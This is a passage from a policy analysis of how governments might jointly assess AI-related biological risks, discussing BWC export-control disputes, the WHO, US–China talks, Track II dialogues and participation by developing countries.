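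Article X of the BWC promises members "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, so an exporting country may cite Article III when it refuses a sale and the importing country may cite Article X when it complains. Past review conferences have said that members should not use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers, but have also called for effective export controls.

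Suppose a university in a middle-income country orders a DNA synthesis machine for vaccine research. The exporting country refuses a licence without giving a reason, and the university has nowhere to appeal. The university's government may suspect that the refusal was more about politics or trade than weapons. When diplomats from the exporting country later propose a shared understanding of the risks of AI and biology, that government may expect it to lead to more restrictions on what its scientists can buy.

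The exporter has a good case too. It may have refused because of intelligence it can't reveal, and an appeals system could force it to choose between exposing a source and supplying a secret weapons programme. Exporting countries therefore insist that each government make the final decision on its own exports.

AI extends the dispute from machines to software. A company that offers a biological model only to approved users acts much like an export licensing officer, but without a treaty or court governing its decisions. The parallel with export controls is even closer when a company blocks a whole region, which resembles an embargo. Nobody has settled whether access to an AI model counts as exchange under Article X, but "scientific and technological information" could easily include a model's weights. Countries that rely on open models could then argue that any limit on open release breaches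 the treaty's bargain.

The August session made some progress on transfers. Delegations agreed a paragraph on restrictions after the facilitators reworded it to recall what earlier conferences had said, although one of its two sub-paragraphs stayed open. India's delegate described small-group talks with the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other.

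On the last afternoon, delegates argued over whether a new advisory group "may", "should" or "will" report on how well cooperation is working. The United States preferred "may" and Iran wanted "will", while Cuba wanted a nearby sentence to say "obstacles" instead of "challenges". The wording affects whether an official document each year records complaints about refused exports.

The dispute matters to anyone who wants scientific advice on AI because the proposed mechanisms for science and cooperation are linked. Delegations rearranged paragraphs so that the decisions on the two would mirror each other. Governments that care most about access have little reason to approve the science mechanism without the cooperation mechanism.

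The cooperation mechanism would pay for projects such as laboratory training and disease surveillance. A group of 20 countries would recommend projects, and the full membership would accept or reject them as one package. India pointed out that members were originally to finance the fund through their compulsory dues, and that negotiators had made payments voluntary to win agreement. Voluntary payments may leave the fund empty, so the states most worried about access could reasonably ask for firm pledges before they sign.

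Exporters could reduce the suspicion without giving up the right to refuse. When a government turns down an order for a machine, it could offer to have a partner laboratory do the same work. A developer that won't release a model could run approved jobs on its own servers. If governments counted these offers alongside refusals, they would at least share the same figures when they disagreed.

### The World Health Organization

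The WHO has more expertise in outbreaks and laboratory safety than any other candidate, and health ministries already use its guidance. It also has practical tools. UNIDIR describes one, the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool, in which a government or laboratory answers a series of questions and receives a risk score and suggestions for what to fix first.

UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) explains that the WHO can help clarify a suspicious event, but it only supplies expert information and doesn't decide whether a state has broken the BWC. This may be an advantage for accidents, because a government is more likely to report a leak to doctors than to a disarmament meeting where rivals could call it a treaty violation. The WHO would therefore be a sensible host for the registry of AI-related incidents and near misses that GovAI proposes, at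 least for accidents.

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO and did so a year later. The WHO lost its largest government contributor, which is also the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. It can still invite American scientists and companies to help with an assessment, but it can't expect the US government to adopt the result. A warning system based on the WHO's health contacts would also need separate arrangements for the United States. Neither the WHO, which includes China, nor the network of AI institutes, which includes the United States, has both countries as members.

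The WHO's members are also busy with a dispute much like the one over Article X. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but governments can't sign it until they finish an annex on pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In May 2026 negotiators agreed that they needed more time and set a deadline of May 2027, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026) reports that a seventh round in July brought no breakthrough. WHO (2026) scheduled an eighth for 14–18 September.

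Adding AI to those negotiations now would probably delay progress on both subjects. The outcome will still affect AI development, because developers may want to train biological models on the data that countries share. A country that supplied data for a useful model could fairly ask to use the model.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could do more together than any other pair of governments. Their companies make most of the leading AI models, and their DNA suppliers have a large share of the world market. Each government can also give orders to its own companies, which neither the BWC nor the WHO can do.

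Their official talks since September 2026 have produced no public commitment on biological risk, and the planned incident channel may not cover it. The agenda already includes trade, weapons and the control of very advanced AI, which leaves little room for laboratories. A dispute over any of these subjects could end the talks on all of them.

A modest first step would be for the United States and China to each name the office that handles biological warnings and have the staff of those offices meet. A second step could be on DNA screening. If China introduced a rule to match the US one, the two governments could compare how many test orders their suppliers stopped.

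Talks between two governments can be useful, but other countries have reason to be uneasy about them. Two governments that agree on which models are dangerous may also agree, without consulting anyone else, on who should be denied access to those models.

### Unofficial dialogues

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts and former officials "Track II". The participants can't commit their governments, so they can try out wording that an official would not risk.

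In February 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), a Chinese non-governmental body, published the results of one such dialogue. Their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* lists seven priorities. It calls on countries to take part in joint assessments of emerging biological risks, including those from AI. It also calls for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws, and for technical safeguards on AI. Other priorities include shared standards for high-risk research, training for younger specialists, and rules against "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

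The two organisations write that American and Chinese participants largely agreed on the nature of the risks. That is the participants' own account, and only one officer from each organisation signed. Still, CACDA would be unlikely to publish a call for joint assessment if Chinese officials strongly opposed the idea. The statement gives the two governments an agenda item on biology that experts from both countries have already accepted.

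The statement concentrates on terrorists and other non-state actors and does not mention state weapons programmes, which probably made agreement easier.

A second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together senior computer scientists from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed several limits on AI systems, including that no system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The series issued a further statement from London in April 2026. Its participants mostly know AI, so a joint session with NTI and CACDA, which mostly know biosecurity, would help both groups.

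Such dialogues produce statements more easily than anything else, but after a few years the statements start to repeat. Organisers could instead ask officials in each capital for one question before every meeting, such as what evidence would persuade them to share test results. If no official ever sends a question, the dialogue has probably lost touch with the governments its organisers hope to influence.

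### Taking part as more than an audience

Most countries have no leading AI developer and few people who know both AI and biology. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the EU funded 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session. Some delegations had only one person available most of the time. When Meyer split the talks into parallel groups, up to five met on the same day, so a single delegate could follow only one. Even Australia's delegate said a small delegation like hers could not be in every room.

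The simplest remedy is to hold fewer meetings at once. Neighbouring countries could also divide the work, with five one-person delegations each following one group and sharing notes in the evening. NTI suggests that non-governmental organisations can help by explaining the science and widening participation. Relying on them too much is risky, because 20 delegations briefed by the same organisation in Washington or Geneva will bring only one point of view.

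Training has to be continuous because officials change jobs. In August, Bencini recognised few people from 2022. If a regional centre trains 20 officials and a third of those remaining leave each year, about six are left after three years (20 × (2/3)³). A course that runs every year, with a few permanent posts at the centre, would serve a region better than one large workshop.

Trained people also need access to the models. An official who sees only the public summary of a test has to take its conclusions on trust. Developers could give a few vetted regional centres the same access to a model that they give Western testers, but without the most hazardous test questions. Those centres could find faults that others miss, such as a safety filter that works in English but fails in Swahili. Their staff also know which laboratory supplies are hard to get locally and what an ordinary order looks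 like, and an assessment needs both kinds of information.

If a centre can't yet protect sensitive material, it should get a general account of the findings, along with help improving its security. Otherwise, some countries will always have to rely on those that can see the evidence to tell them what it means.

Governments will also ask what they gain. A health ministry with a measles outbreak and an empty laboratory may not care much about a pathogen that nobody has made. It has more reason to take part if the programme also pays for disease surveillance, computing time or AI tools for local diseases. RAND's Risk Index Observatory, which UNIDIR describes, grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk so that governments can identify the dangerous ones without restricting the others. An international list of low-risk tools that anyone may use would ease some of the concern about Article X without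 requiring the owners of dangerous tools to give anything up.

A country participates properly when it can change the result, which means it can put a question on the agenda, supply an author and have its dissent published. An invitation to comment on a finished draft gives it none of these powers.

### A few powers, everyone, or both

Five or six governments could meet quickly, protect sensitive evidence and act on what they learned. A group of the United States, China, the EU, Britain and India would include most leading AI developers and a large share of DNA suppliers. It would also follow Lewis's advice to keep the number of participants low. But the August session suggests that group size is not the main obstacle. The United States and Russia were among the most frequent objectors, and a group of major powers would probably include at least one of them.

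An invented example shows how little difference the other countries might make. Suppose 119 delegations must all accept a text. Three of them each have a 70% chance of accepting it, and the other 116 each have a 99.9% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is about 31%. Excluding the 116 would raise that only to 34% (0.7³), while persuading one of the three to accept would raise it to about 44%.

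A small group would also leave the gaps in other countries open, and governments outside it would have no part in its findings. Many importing countries already resent the Australia Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. They would probably resent a small group on AI and biology too, and be slow to copy its rules.

A body open to everyone avoids that resentment and saves governments from making many separate arrangements. The 189 BWC members would need 17,766 arrangements (189 × 188 ÷ 2) for every pair to exchange contact details, whereas one office could keep a list with 189 entries. The BWC already asks members to name national contact points, who could at least forward a warning about AI to the right person. But such a body could not safely discuss a fault that nobody has fixed, and a single member could hold up its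 conclusions for years.

Dividing the work would be better. Independent experts would write the joint assessment. The institutes' network would compare test results among its members, and the NTI and Concordia AI working group would discuss methods with Chinese evaluators. Governments would send warnings directly to the other governments concerned. The WHO would collect reports of accidents, with a separate arrangement for the United States, and all governments would hear and debate the findings each year at the BWC.

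Much of this could begin without consensus. Any BWC member can submit a working paper, and members submitted 44 at the December 2025 meeting. Three governments from different regions, such as Brazil, China and Britain, could sponsor a joint assessment and submit it as a paper in 2027. Other members would not have to approve the text. If the science mechanism exists by then, it could take over the yearly update. Otherwise, the sponsors could submit another paper the following year.

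A divided system also has drawbacks. Small delegations would have more meetings to attend, and one body might not receive a finding it needed from another. Someone would have to follow the work of all the bodies, and one or two people at the BWC's support unit, paid for by the sponsors, might be enough. They could publish a single calendar and a list of which body is dealing with each question. They would have no power to make a company hand over its records or to enter a laboratory. A government using AI in a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to tell any of these bodies.
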